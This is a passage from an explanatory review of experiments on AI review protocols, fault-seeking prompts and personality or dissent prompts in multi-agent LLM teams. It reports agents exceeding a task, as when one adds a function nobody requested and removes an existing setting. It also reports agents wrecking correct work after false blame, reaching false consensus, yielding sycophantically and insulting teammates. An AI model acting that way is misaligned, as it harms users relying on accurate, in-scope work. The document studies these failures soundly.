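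Using a different model looks more promising. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the work caught 42.7% of the same planted errors, while one such review plus one by a different model caught 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than diversity. Repeating one model adds little. When Mahmud sampled five verdicts from each of three models, each model's five verdicts all agreed on 93% to 94% of modules. Different models also share many errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading judges together carried about as much information as two independent votes.

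The clearest example of the need for evidence comes from *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). More than 80 agents, including dedicated adversarial reviewers, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw, but a single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist. In this one case, hostile instructions evidently did not stop the agents from agreeing on something false.

### How Adversarial Review works

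In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) built a three-role protocol that combines a fresh context with structured disagreement between two agents. They later added a requirement for evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role, so differences between models do not affect the comparison.

1. The main agent writes an artifact, which is either code or a plan.
2. A reviewer, running as a separate subagent, reads the task and the artifact. It writes a review that ends by approving the artifact or asking for changes.
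3. A critic reads the same material and the review. It judges whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any, then agrees or disagrees.
4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a new review and the critic judges again, for up to five rounds. This is the inner loop, and the artifact stays frozen throughout it.
5. The main agent edits the artifact to address the agreed review, and a new inner loop begins on the new version. This is the outer loop. It ends when the reviewer finds no flaw at the first attempt and the critic agrees immediately.

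Freezing the artifact keeps the main agent from acting on an objection that the critic is about to refute. Under the strict stopping rule, any argument between reviewer and critic leads to another version, even if they end up approving the code.

The protocol's prompts are polite despite its name. The reviewer's begins, "You are a senior software engineer reviewing a code artifact." The critic has to critique "a fellow engineer's code review" and answer, "Is every issue the reviewer flagged actually a real bug?", so it must look for false alarms as well as missed faults. The reviewer's prompt for pull requests, which are proposed code changes, includes the instruction, "If the diff looks correct, say so." Neither agent has to assume that the code is broken, so the experiment does not test an adversarial persona in the sense of the running example.

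Qiu and Gill first tried the protocol on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them rated hard. They compared it with five other methods, including Self-Refine and MARS (Multi-Agent Review System). In Self-Refine, the agent that writes the code also criticises and revises it. MARS uses three reviewers that cannot see one another's work and a fourth agent that weighs their reviews.

| Method | Agents | All problems solved | Hard problems solved |
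|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

Qiu and Gill report 85% for MARS in one passage, but their table and the five-point lead they state for their own protocol both imply 82%.

The single reviewer had the same prompt as the reviewer in Adversarial Review, including the identity sentence, so that sentence cannot explain the ten-point difference between them. The sentence also did not help on its own, since code reviewed once passed as often as unreviewed code.

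The critic may explain the gain, but much of it might come from the extra attempts. After a single review, the main agent edited the code once, while Adversarial Review could send the code back repeatedly. A fairer control would let the lone reviewer repeat the cycle until it found nothing wrong. Another would use as many tokens as Adversarial Review to generate several independent solutions and choose among them.

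The sample is also small. With 105 problems, Adversarial Review's five-point lead over MARS is about five problems. The most favourable case for Adversarial Review is that it solved everything MARS solved and five more. Even then, if the two were equally good, all five problems would favour the same system one time in sixteen by chance. The ten-problem lead over a single reviewer is better evidence, though its strength depends on how many problems only the single reviewer solved.

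### False consensus on real pull requests

The ranking reversed when Qiu and Gill tested the reviews themselves. They ran only the inner loop on 100 real pull requests from the SWE-PRBench benchmark, since there was no code to rewrite. GPT-5.2 matched each method's comments against human reviewers' comments. Adversarial Review came last, with an F1 of 0.457. A single reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two independent reviewers 0.503.

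Two cases suggest why. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three hedged concerns. The critic accepted them all and added a speculative bug of its own. A formatting step turned each item into a separate comment, and the judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. The F1 for that pull request was 0.250.

In the other, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a concern about a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed. The reviewer rebutted it with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic conceded, so the final review omitted the bug and scored 0.286. MARS, whose reviewers never argue with one another, caught the same bug and scored 0.667.

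In both cases the agents reached a false consensus, agreeing on something that the evidence before them did not support. Asking for more hostility might not have fixed both. A more stubborn critic might have kept objecting to the real bug in the approved change, but a more suspicious one might have added speculation to the review that already had too much.

Qiu and Gill instead changed the rules so that a critic that disagreed with a reported bug had to choose between two labels, one for citing code that contradicted the report and one for stating a doubt it could not support with code. If the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise or drop the report. If the critic only had a doubt, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed or refuted the bug. The prompt also told the reviewer to keep every finding the critic accepted, and not to approve a change merely because the critic called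 a concern speculative.

The revised prompt raised F1 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested, with the same two agents and the same connections between them. This is the study's best evidence that wording matters. The revision changed the instructions about evidence and procedure and left each agent's character the same. Because it combined several rules, the requirement to cite code may account for only part of the gain. Some of the gain may also come from fitting the prompt to the benchmark, since Qiu and Gill scored the revision on the same benchmark that had exposed the failures. The lead over two independent reviewers was 0.03, which is modest for 100 pull requests. The scoring can also count a correct comment as an error if no human reviewer made it.

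### Repairing whole repositories

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and an agent's patch succeeds if it passes hidden tests. Qiu and Gill ran each method in Claude Code. They used the original version of the protocol, without the evidence rule, and wrote it as a text file, so the main agent had to follow the steps without software enforcing them.

Adversarial Review resolved 75.2% of the 500 issues, MARS 72.6%, and Claude Code without a review protocol 71.6%. Adversarial Review therefore resolved 18 more issues than plain Claude Code. Chance could explain that lead if the two methods had different outcomes on more than about 80 issues, but the published totals do not show how often they differed.

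The protocol also used about 4.5 times as many tokens as plain Claude Code, and it added a planning stage. Before editing the code, the main agent had to write a plan covering the root cause, a proposed fix, the alternatives and the risks, which the reviewer and critic then examined. Neither MARS nor the plain agent had this stage, so planning could account for some or all of the gain.

The most successful case was a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, where clearing a chart also erased settings that hid certain labels. Plain Claude Code and MARS restored the settings afterwards, in patches of 45 and 50 lines, and both failed the hidden tests. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it. The main agent then removed the reset that was erasing the settings, and its patch of about 20 lines passed. Qiu and Gill credit the exchange between reviewer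 and critic, which did redirect the work. But the protocol had also required the agent to identify the root cause in writing, and that could explain the success equally well.

In another case, the same exchange caused a failure on a simple task, which was to add one option to a table writer in the astronomy library Astropy. Plain Claude Code did this correctly in 24 lines. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer raised the possibility that a user might call the reading function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the request. The main agent added a new reading function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed. An evidence rule might not have prevented this, because a reviewer can cite real code to support a change nobody requested.

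### What fault-seeking wording does

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of wording by holding the code and the rest of the prompt constant. It tested eight models on 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. One comparison changed the instruction from "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines" to "identify potential violations" of them. In another, the prompt stated that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE, regardless of whether it was actually vulnerable. The table shows how many percentage points the results changed under the more alarming wording.

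| Model | Look for violations: vulnerabilities caught | Look for violations: false alarms | Marked vulnerable: vulnerabilities caught | Marked vulnerable: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +15.0 | +10.6 | +9.2 | +9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | +29.7 | +25.7 | +40.9 | +44.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +22.0 | +19.7 | +25.4 | +20.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +30.4 | +30.4 | +27.7 | +24.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +26.0 | +15.3 | −9.4 | −13.5 |
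| GPT-5.2 | +11.5 | +13.8 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.9 | +23.4 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5.6 | +7.6 | +4.3 | +5.3 |

Every model caught more vulnerabilities when told to look for violations, but false alarms rose by a similar amount. Half of the code was vulnerable, so flagging extra pieces at random would have produced much the same pattern. The instruction mostly made the models more likely to flag code and did little to help them tell vulnerable code from harmless code. Shahriar and colleagues also found that models often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the vulnerability.

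These figures compare an alarming prompt with a reassuring one, so they overstate what a developer would gain or lose by starting from a neutral prompt. Shahriar and colleagues also made comparisons with a neutral prompt, and for seven of the eight models, any task wording that raised detection raised false alarms by more. Warning the model that a missed vulnerability could lead to a security breach barely changed detection on average, perhaps because a model in a security-reviewer role already accounts for that risk.

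Telling the models that somebody had already marked the code as vulnerable had a less predictable effect. GPT-5.2 and Mistral flagged less code after reading this claim. "Assume the code is broken" is a similar kind of claim, so a developer cannot count on it to push every model in the same direction. The test was limited because the models had only ten words to explain each verdict. An agent that can run the code could check its suspicions, so flagging more code might help it confirm more faults.

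Some developers not only tell a reviewer to be suspicious but also require every review to report at least one problem. A reviewer that obeys this rule will raise a false alarm on any change with no faults. The closest controlled tests push a reviewer to find more problems after it has already reported. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared a reviewer that made a single pass with an agent that reviewed its own findings and looked for bugs it had missed, using 174 pull requests. With GPT-5.2, recall was 27.0% for the single pass and 32.8% for the agent, but the number of useful comments for each useless one fell from 5.11 to 1.95. The published rates imply that the agent caught 10 more known bugs and made about 160 more useless comments. The agent also made extra passes over the code, so the effect of the wording is unclear.

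Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, found a similar trade-off when a reviewer put questions to the author, received answers, and then looked for new errors in a second round. Recall rose from 0.53 to 0.61, but precision fell from 0.30 to 0.20 and average false positives per item rose from 5.2 to 8.5. Song attributes this to pressure to produce findings after the easy errors have run out. But an independent second review, with no knowledge of the first, added even more false positives, so pooling the findings of two reviews may be enough to produce the effect without that pressure.

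Even asking for a fuller answer can change a reviewer's verdict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models review short programs, once giving only a verdict and once adding an explanation and a proposed fix. Asking for the explanation and fix raised the share of correct programs rejected from 3.7% to 5.9%, while the share of faulty programs accepted barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. When the models correctly rejected a program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests. The false rejection rates had been 10.6% and 16.0% before Farrag checked disputed programs against their written requirements and found that some apparent false alarms were real bugs that the benchmark's tests had missed.

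The order of the reason and the verdict also matters. When Mahmud asked three of the more error-prone models to give their reason first, accuracy rose by an average of 8 points. Telling them to trace the logic step by step after they had given a verdict did not help. A reviewer that must cite evidence should therefore do so before it decides.

### When extra alarms cost more than extra bugs

In this invented example, a team has 100 code changes, 20 of them faulty, and tries a neutral reviewer and an adversarial one.

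| | Neutral reviewer | Adversarial reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Sound changes flagged | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Precision | 12/16 = 75% | 16/32 = 50% |
| Recall | 12/20 = 60% | 16/20 = 80% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The adversarial reviewer catches four more faults and raises 12 more false alarms. If B is the cost of a missed fault and A the cost of a false alarm, it is worth using when

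4 × B > 12 × A

or when a missed fault costs more than three times as much as a false alarm. If a developer needs half an hour to dismiss an alarm, the threshold is an hour and a half. Many bugs cost far more than that once customers have the software, so the adversarial reviewer may be the better choice here despite its lower F1. F1 ignores what each kind of mistake costs.

The adversarial reviewer is harder to justify when faults are rare. If both reviewers keep the same detection and false-alarm rates but only two changes in 100 are faulty, the adversarial reviewer catches 0.4 more faults on average and raises 14.7 more false alarms. It is then the better choice only if a missed fault does more than about 37 times as much harm as a false alarm. People may also stop reading a reviewer that is usually wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that the software project curl ended its bug bounty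 programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

False alarms do more harm when an agent acts on them without asking anyone. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) let 14 models reach a correct result and then falsely blamed their work for a later failure. The worst model damaged its correct work in 60% of runs. The test was deliberately hard because the agents had no access to the facts that would have disproved the accusation, whereas in most code reviews an agent can at least run the tests. Accurate criticism carries some risk too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents that were told only that their work had failed a check repaired a third to a half of their mistakes in one round, but the rate at which they broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 points.

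In the invented example, if the main agent broke correct code in response to one in three false alarms, the 12 extra false alarms would lead to four new faults, cancelling out the four extra faults caught. A team can lower that risk by having the harness block any edit until the reviewer supplies a test that fails on the current code.

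## Experiments with personality and dissent in groups

The reviewer and critic in Adversarial Review sometimes reached a false consensus, although their prompts asked them to check each other. A developer might try to prevent that by prompting agents to be more disagreeable, or by adding one member whose prompt tells it to dissent. In experiments, such prompts have usually changed how agents talk to one another but have seldom improved what the group produces.

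### Disagreeable teams at three kinds of work

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) added personality prompts to teams built on four models from 2024 and 2025. The prompts use the Big Five, psychology's standard model of personality, whose traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists mark the ends of each trait with pairs of opposite adjectives, such as unkind and kind. Keluskar and colleagues graded seven pairs for agreeableness on a nine-step scale of intensity. At the second-lowest step, each agent's system prompt began with seven descriptions, including "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish". The second-highest step used the opposite adjectives. Neither version included advice on how to do the work.

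The teams did three kinds of task. In coding, three agents discussed a game and revised a shared code file. In research, five agents discussed a topic and proposed an idea for a study. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a consumer product by making, accepting or abandoning offers. A model judge counted the milestones each coding or research team reached, and the bargaining score was the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

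To measure communication, a model labelled each part of a message as a question, a disagreement, a suggestion or an acknowledgment. The measure is

φ = (questions + disagreements + suggestions) / (questions + disagreements + suggestions + acknowledgments)

An ordinary GPT-4o team had a φ of 0.44 in coding, so more than half of its labelled acts accepted something a teammate had said. With the disagreeable prompt, φ rose to between 0.93 and 0.95 in all four models. In Claude, GPT-4o and Grok-3, about half of all acts were disagreements. DeepSeek's agents disagreed much less often, but made more suggestions and rarely acknowledged anyone else's. Claude's agents insulted one another ("you incompetent fool"), while GPT-4o's were curt but not abusive. Insults and sound objections both raise φ, so a team with a high φ did not necessarily examine its ideas more carefully.

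The table gives each result first without a personality prompt and then with low agreeableness.

| Model | Coding milestones | Research milestones | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |

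The paper's summary table gives Claude's usual rate of deals as 40%, but its detailed bargaining results and its text both give 31%.

In coding, only Grok-3's decline was statistically significant. In research, every model except Claude lost at least 30% of its milestones. In bargaining, the three models that had made any deals now made almost none. High agreeableness had the opposite effect, raising the deal rate to 71% for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude. More deals are not necessarily better, since the deal rate does not measure what each side gained, and a seller who accepts every offer may get a poor price.

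An agent told to be "very uncooperative" might simply read that as an order to refuse. To test this, Keluskar and colleagues explicitly told some agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the usual 95%, while those told never to accept did so in 63%. DeepSeek showed the reverse pattern, with 47% for disagreeable agents and 87% for those told never to accept. The adjectives therefore had a different effect from an order never to accept, although agents given either kind of prompt made almost no deals.

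The other traits tested, conscientiousness and openness, did not produce the same shift in communication. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a separate study of three models in which agreeableness was also the main trait behind cooperation.

### Why code may suffer less

Keluskar and colleagues propose that bad communication does less harm when a team is writing code. A program has to satisfy rules of syntax and a specification, however rudely the agents speak. If one agent tells another to "just fix this mess", the other can still open the file and fix it. Research ideas have no such constraints. If nobody acknowledges a proposal, the team may never settle on one to develop. In bargaining, the outcome is itself an agreement, so a personality that discourages agreement affects it directly.

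The explanation is plausible, but the coding results are weak evidence for it. Scores fell in three of the four models, and the test was too small to rule out substantial harm. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval ran from a small improvement to a loss about as large, in standardised terms, as the one in research. DeepSeek's ordinary coding score is 10.7 here but 12.1 elsewhere in the paper, and the higher figure would make its loss 27%. In the same set of tests, a prompt for low openness cut DeepSeek's coding milestones from 10.7 to 5.7, and even that drop was not statistically significant.

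Ratings of the code do not settle the matter either. A judge scored its quality from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o's ordinary teams already averaged 1.0, the minimum, so hostility could not have lowered their score.

The tasks also differed in team size, with five members for research and three for coding. Claude did as well as usual in research despite writing free text. A cleaner test would give the same team the same task with and without a strict output format. For now, a developer can expect a disagreeable team to do worse at open-ended research on most of these models, and should not assume that its coding will be unaffected.

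### Loaded adjectives or a disagreeable character

"Unkind" and "selfish" are insults as well as descriptions, so Keluskar and colleagues also tried a milder prompt. It described an agent as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. With this wording, the models no longer behaved alike, and φ was 0.52 for GPT-4o, 0.44 for Grok-3 and 0.89 for DeepSeek.

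The results also improved, but unevenly. GPT-4o's research teams recovered most of their loss, reaching 8.9 milestones. Grok-3's and DeepSeek's teams reached 12.4 and 6.1, almost no better than under the hostile prompt. Agents made deals again, but less often than usual, at 16% for GPT-4o, 10% for Claude and 7% for DeepSeek.

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that loaded adjectives amplify the effect of low agreeableness but don't cause all of it. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the trait, because the milder prompt also describes a different person. A candid colleague need not be selfish or distrustful, and the theory of correlated traits predicts that each of these words will also evoke related traits. A developer who wants a less agreeable teammate could reasonably write either prompt, but on GPT-4o one led to 3.5 research milestones and the other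 to 8.9.

Grok-3's results also raise a doubt about the proposed mechanism. Under the milder prompt, its φ stayed at the usual 0.44, but its research milestones fell by more than a quarter. The φ figures appear to come from the coding tasks, so the prompt may still have changed communication in the research tasks. If it did not, something other than the balance of questions, disagreements and acknowledgments caused the drop.

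### One challenger in an ordinary team

A team with one dissenter among cooperative agents is more realistic than a team made up entirely of selfish ones, which few developers would want. Keluskar and colleagues piloted the one-dissenter design by giving the disagreeable prompt to a single agent and varying its position in the team. The figures are milestones, and the coding scores for ordinary teams differ slightly from those above because the paper reports two sets.

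| Model and task | Ordinary team | All disagreeable | Challenger first | Challenger second | Challenger third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, coding | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o, research | 10.5 | 3.5 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Grok-3, coding | 14.2 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Grok-3, research | 17.0 | 11.8 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, coding | 12.1 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 10.1 |
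| DeepSeek V3.1, research | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 |

Keluskar and colleagues recommend low agreeableness only for a challenger in the lead position, where they say it can match or slightly exceed an ordinary team. Their results only partly support this. A leading challenger lowered the score less than one placed later in four of the six rows, but none of the 18 challenger teams scored higher than the ordinary team in the same row. A single challenger was sometimes worse than a team made up entirely of disagreeable agents. For example, Grok-3's coding score was 7.1 with a challenger in second place and 10.9 when every agent was disagreeable.

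A critic might still be useful. The challenger was told to be cold and harsh, but its personality description didn't include instructions to look for mistakes or give reasons. Adding those instructions might improve the results, but the benefit could then come from the procedure rather than from the personality.

### An adversary that would not oppose anyone

A dissenting persona can only help if the model adopts it. Work from 2024 found that personas weakened during debate. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) found a more basic failure, in which the model did not adopt the adversarial persona even at the start.

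In each of 40 sessions, agents drafted a constitution for an imaginary nation of AI agents. One model played every part in a session, and the experiment covered six model families. The five regular debaters included an Idealist, a Libertarian and a Global Digital Rights Expert. Half of the sessions added the "Hegemon", an authoritarian opponent who could consult three texts on authoritarian constitutions. The debaters first wrote proposals independently, then reacted to the pooled proposals and made their final arguments. A neutral secretary wrote the draft, and the debaters voted on each provision.

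The Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions when run on Z-AI's GLM-4.5-Air. It voted for every provision when run on Mistral Small 3.2 or on Elephant Alpha, a model from an undisclosed developer. These results come from only four sessions with Mistral and two with each of the other models.

Social pressure can't explain the collapse, because the Hegemon's opening proposals with Mistral and Elephant already looked like everyone else's, and it had written them without seeing any others. The Libertarian also dissented less with these models, voting against 3% of provisions with Mistral and none with Elephant, compared with 37% with Gemini. Mistral and Elephant may therefore tend not to vote against anything, whatever persona the prompt describes.

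Even a working adversary made no detectable difference to the constitutions. Those written with a Hegemon covered the same themes as those written without one, and were about as far from existing human law. The procedure gave the Hegemon little chance to influence the text, since it had one vote in six and voted only after the secretary had written the text. An adversary with a veto might have had more effect. The comparison of themes was also coarse, because a clause on governance could become more authoritarian without changing its theme.

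The order in which the software happened to load the agents had a larger effect than the adversary. It was alphabetical by file name, so the Digital Rights Expert's proposals always came first. That persona supplied 36% of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a source, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters. They attribute the difference to the order, although the Expert also had its own set of documents to consult. Someone who hadn't noticed the loading order could easily have concluded that expert personas are more persuasive.

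### Disagreement that leaves the answer alone

In other experiments, the agents did argue but barely changed their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates between two or three agents on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. On each turn, an agent received an instruction to be friendly and seek common ground, an instruction to be hostile and stress-test positions, or no instruction about tone. Some groups used three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, others used three different GPT-5.6 models, and others combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, two models from other developers.

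Tone had a large effect on what the agents said. Depending on the group, they strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A separate judge mostly gave the replies the same ratings as the agents did, without seeing those ratings or the tone instruction. When every member was the same model, hostility usually produced qualified agreement. Mixed groups were more likely to lean towards disagreement, but only 9 of 7,797 replies were outright rejections.

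The agents' answers to the survey questions hardly changed. In two-member debates, they switched options on 4% to 5% of turns, and 92% to 97% of the time they ended with the option they started with. Qian then secretly instructed one agent to argue against the other's main point. The other agent leaned towards disagreement in 76% of its replies, compared with 26% in the original debates, but it switched options in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates.

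Keeping an opinion is not an error, and many of these agents probably agreed from the beginning, since they strongly agreed with most of what they heard even without any tone instruction. The result matters because a developer could read a heated transcript and wrongly conclude that the debate had tested the answer. In one debate, an agent changed its mind after the other pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first agent had not considered. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of relying on different behavior. This study didn't test that advice, but it fits Heng's experiment, in which supplying one missing fact helped a team far more than adding a planner and a verifier did.

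Agents revise their answers more readily when a problem has a right answer that they can work out. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. Teams of agents discussed one character at a time. On puzzles with four characters, the accuracy of individual agents rose from 35% before the debate to 77% after. The study had no control group of agents that reconsidered alone for the same number of steps, so extra computation may account for some of the gain.

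Majorities still had a strong influence. When Gemini 2.5 Flash began a round as part of a wrong majority, it ended with the right answer 34% of the time. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 4% of the time in one of its teams. After adjustment for other factors, final accuracy was about 8.5 percentage points higher on puzzles where the team started without a clear majority. Mixing different models also helped a little, if the models were strong. Wu and colleagues gave none of the agents a persona, so this disagreement came from the agents reasoning differently. The results are evidence that independent attempts are useful, but they don't show that a prompt asking for dissent would produce the same benefit.

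In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Shahrokhian and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of persona diversity. Pairs of agents labelled 579 passages from online mathematics tutoring, using eight categories such as encouragement and instruction. Each agent had a bold, empathetic or balanced persona, and some pairs shared a persona while others did not. If a pair kept disagreeing, a third agent decided. The agents ran on small open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

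Mixed pairs were less likely to agree immediately in four of the six models, where the odds fell by 20% to 46%. They usually reached agreement later, and mixing personas did not bring the final labels closer to those of human coders in any model. Single agents mostly did as well as the teams or better. Of 432 detailed comparisons, 70 showed a reliable difference, and the single agent did better in 65 of them. The five in which the team did better all came from one model and one category. Borchers and colleagues read 900 turns of discussion from those five cases and found that the agents gave a reason in only about 80.

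Most categories were rare, so a small improvement in assigning them could be hard to see in overall accuracy. Based on the published frequencies, an agent that never assigned any category would match the human coders on about 92% of the yes-or-no decisions, more than any of the six models did. Still, a developer would need some evidence of improvement to justify the longer discussions, and this experiment found almost none.

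### Matching an agent to a person

The best personality for an agent may depend on the person it works with. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) tested this in a randomised experiment that paired 1,258 people with agents running on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace, but only the person could submit an advertisement.

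The participants answered ten questions about their own personality. The researchers then randomly set each of the agent's Big Five traits to high or low. This isolates the effect of the persona unusually well, because every agent had a personality prompt and the same model, tools and task. Another 1,168 people rated the 7,266 finished advertisements on text, images and their own likelihood of clicking.

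On average, a conscientious agent lowered the quality of the text and an extraverted one raised it. To find out whether the effect depended on the person, Ju and Aral fitted a model that included, for each pair of traits, the term

β × (person's trait) × (agent's trait)

where the person's trait runs from 0 to 1 and the agent's is 0 for low or 1 for high. β measures how much the effect of the agent's trait changes between people at opposite ends of the scale. The largest of the 25 effects on overall quality was for extraverted people with conscientious agents, at −0.39 standard deviations. Conscientious people with agreeable agents came next, at −0.29, followed by neurotic people with conscientious agents, at −0.26.

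These figures compare the two extremes of a personality scale. For two people a quarter of the scale apart, the difference of 0.39 standard deviations falls to about 0.1, or roughly 0.14 points on the seven-point rating scale. The prompts had only small effects on the agents' own messages, between 0.12 and 0.17 standard deviations on checks designed to detect each trait. In the three worst pairings, the agents pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more than agents with the opposite setting. This may partly explain the poorer work, but the finding comes from a later analysis of chat logs that a model had labelled. No pairing reliably affected how well people thought they had worked with their partner.

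Ju and Aral also ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X. Advertisements whose text quality scored one standard deviation higher had a 7.0% higher click-through rate. They multiply this by 0.39 to estimate that pairing could change click-through rates by about 2.7%. This estimate combines two separate results, and the 7.0% figure is an association between text quality and clicks, so the estimate isn't a measured effect of personality on clicks. Ju and Aral also founded a company that sells AI personalisation, which gives them a commercial interest in large effects.

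Which pairings work well or badly may matter more to developers than the size of any one effect. The best pairings listed in MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) include extraverts with extraverted agents and conscientious people with conscientious ones, although MIT Sloan's *What is personality pairing?* defines the practice as giving agents traits that complement those of their users. Open people also did well with conscientious agents, so neither complementary nor similar traits are a reliable rule. Ju and Aral acknowledge that they could not fully predict the pairings and that the results may not carry over to other models or to tasks such as coding.

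The average effect of a fixed persona can therefore hide gains for some users and losses for others. A developer who adjusts an agent's manner until it feels right has tested it only on themselves, and colleagues with different personalities may do worse with it.

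## Repeated tests: does a persona last over turns, wordings and models

A developer who tunes a persona by feel has usually tested it only in short sessions, with one wording and on one model. In regular use, sessions run for hours, somebody edits the prompt, and the model changes. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), companies retire proprietary models roughly every 12 months, and every product built on a retired model has to move to another.

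A persona can last in how a model describes itself, how it sounds or what it does. After 200 turns, the security reviewer might still call itself a senior security engineer but no longer sound blunt, or no longer trace outside inputs through the code. Researchers measure self-description with questionnaires, tone with ratings by people or models, and behavior with tasks. These measurements often disagree, so a claim that a persona is "stable" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researcher used.

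### Questionnaires and conduct

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared what 12 chat models reported about themselves with what they did. The models ranged from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They filled in standard questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals, and then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

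- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones.
- **Social bias.** It pairs terms for two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty.** It answers factual questions, states its confidence and later states it again. Han and colleagues compared its confidence with its accuracy, and the two statements with each other.
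- **Sycophancy.** It answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. The score records whether it gives way.

Han and colleagues tested each model 27 times in every condition, repeating each combination of three ordinary system prompts and three levels of randomness three times. They then estimated how each self-reported trait related to each behaviour. About 24% of these relationships were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B reached 82% and was the only model clearly above chance.

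Those results concern the models' default traits. To test assigned personas, Han and colleagues used trait words to make models agreeable and measured sycophancy, then used others to make them self-regulated and measured risk-taking. They wrote each persona in three ways and asked how well a model's scores revealed that it had received one:

log odds(persona present) = constant + β × (standardised score) + other terms

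For the agreeable persona, β for self-reported agreeableness was between 3.6 and 4.4, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by at least 37. For sycophancy, β was between −0.05 and 0.32, so the same increase multiplied the odds by at most 1.4. Questionnaire scores also predicted the self-regulated persona (β between 2.2 and 2.9), but risk-taking did not (β between −0.14 and 0.20, never significant).

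The questionnaire result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has just been told it is agreeable has the answers in its context. The behavioural result is also limited, because it assumes that an agreeable model should give way on moral dilemmas as agreeable people tend to, and it covers only two pairings of persona and task.

Other experiments show that personality prompts can change behaviour a good deal. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used lists of adjectives to assign personalities to five models. Their prompt for low conscientiousness, which ended with "extremely negligent, and extremely careless", lowered scores for general knowledge, truthfulness, ethics and resistance to sycophancy, though unevenly. GPT-4.1's scores changed on both knowledge and safety tests, while some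 other models' scores changed only on safety tests. The drop is not surprising, because telling a model to be careless is close to telling it to do badly. A personality questionnaire is still a poor guide to which behaviour a persona will change.

### Steady self-reports and a fading manner

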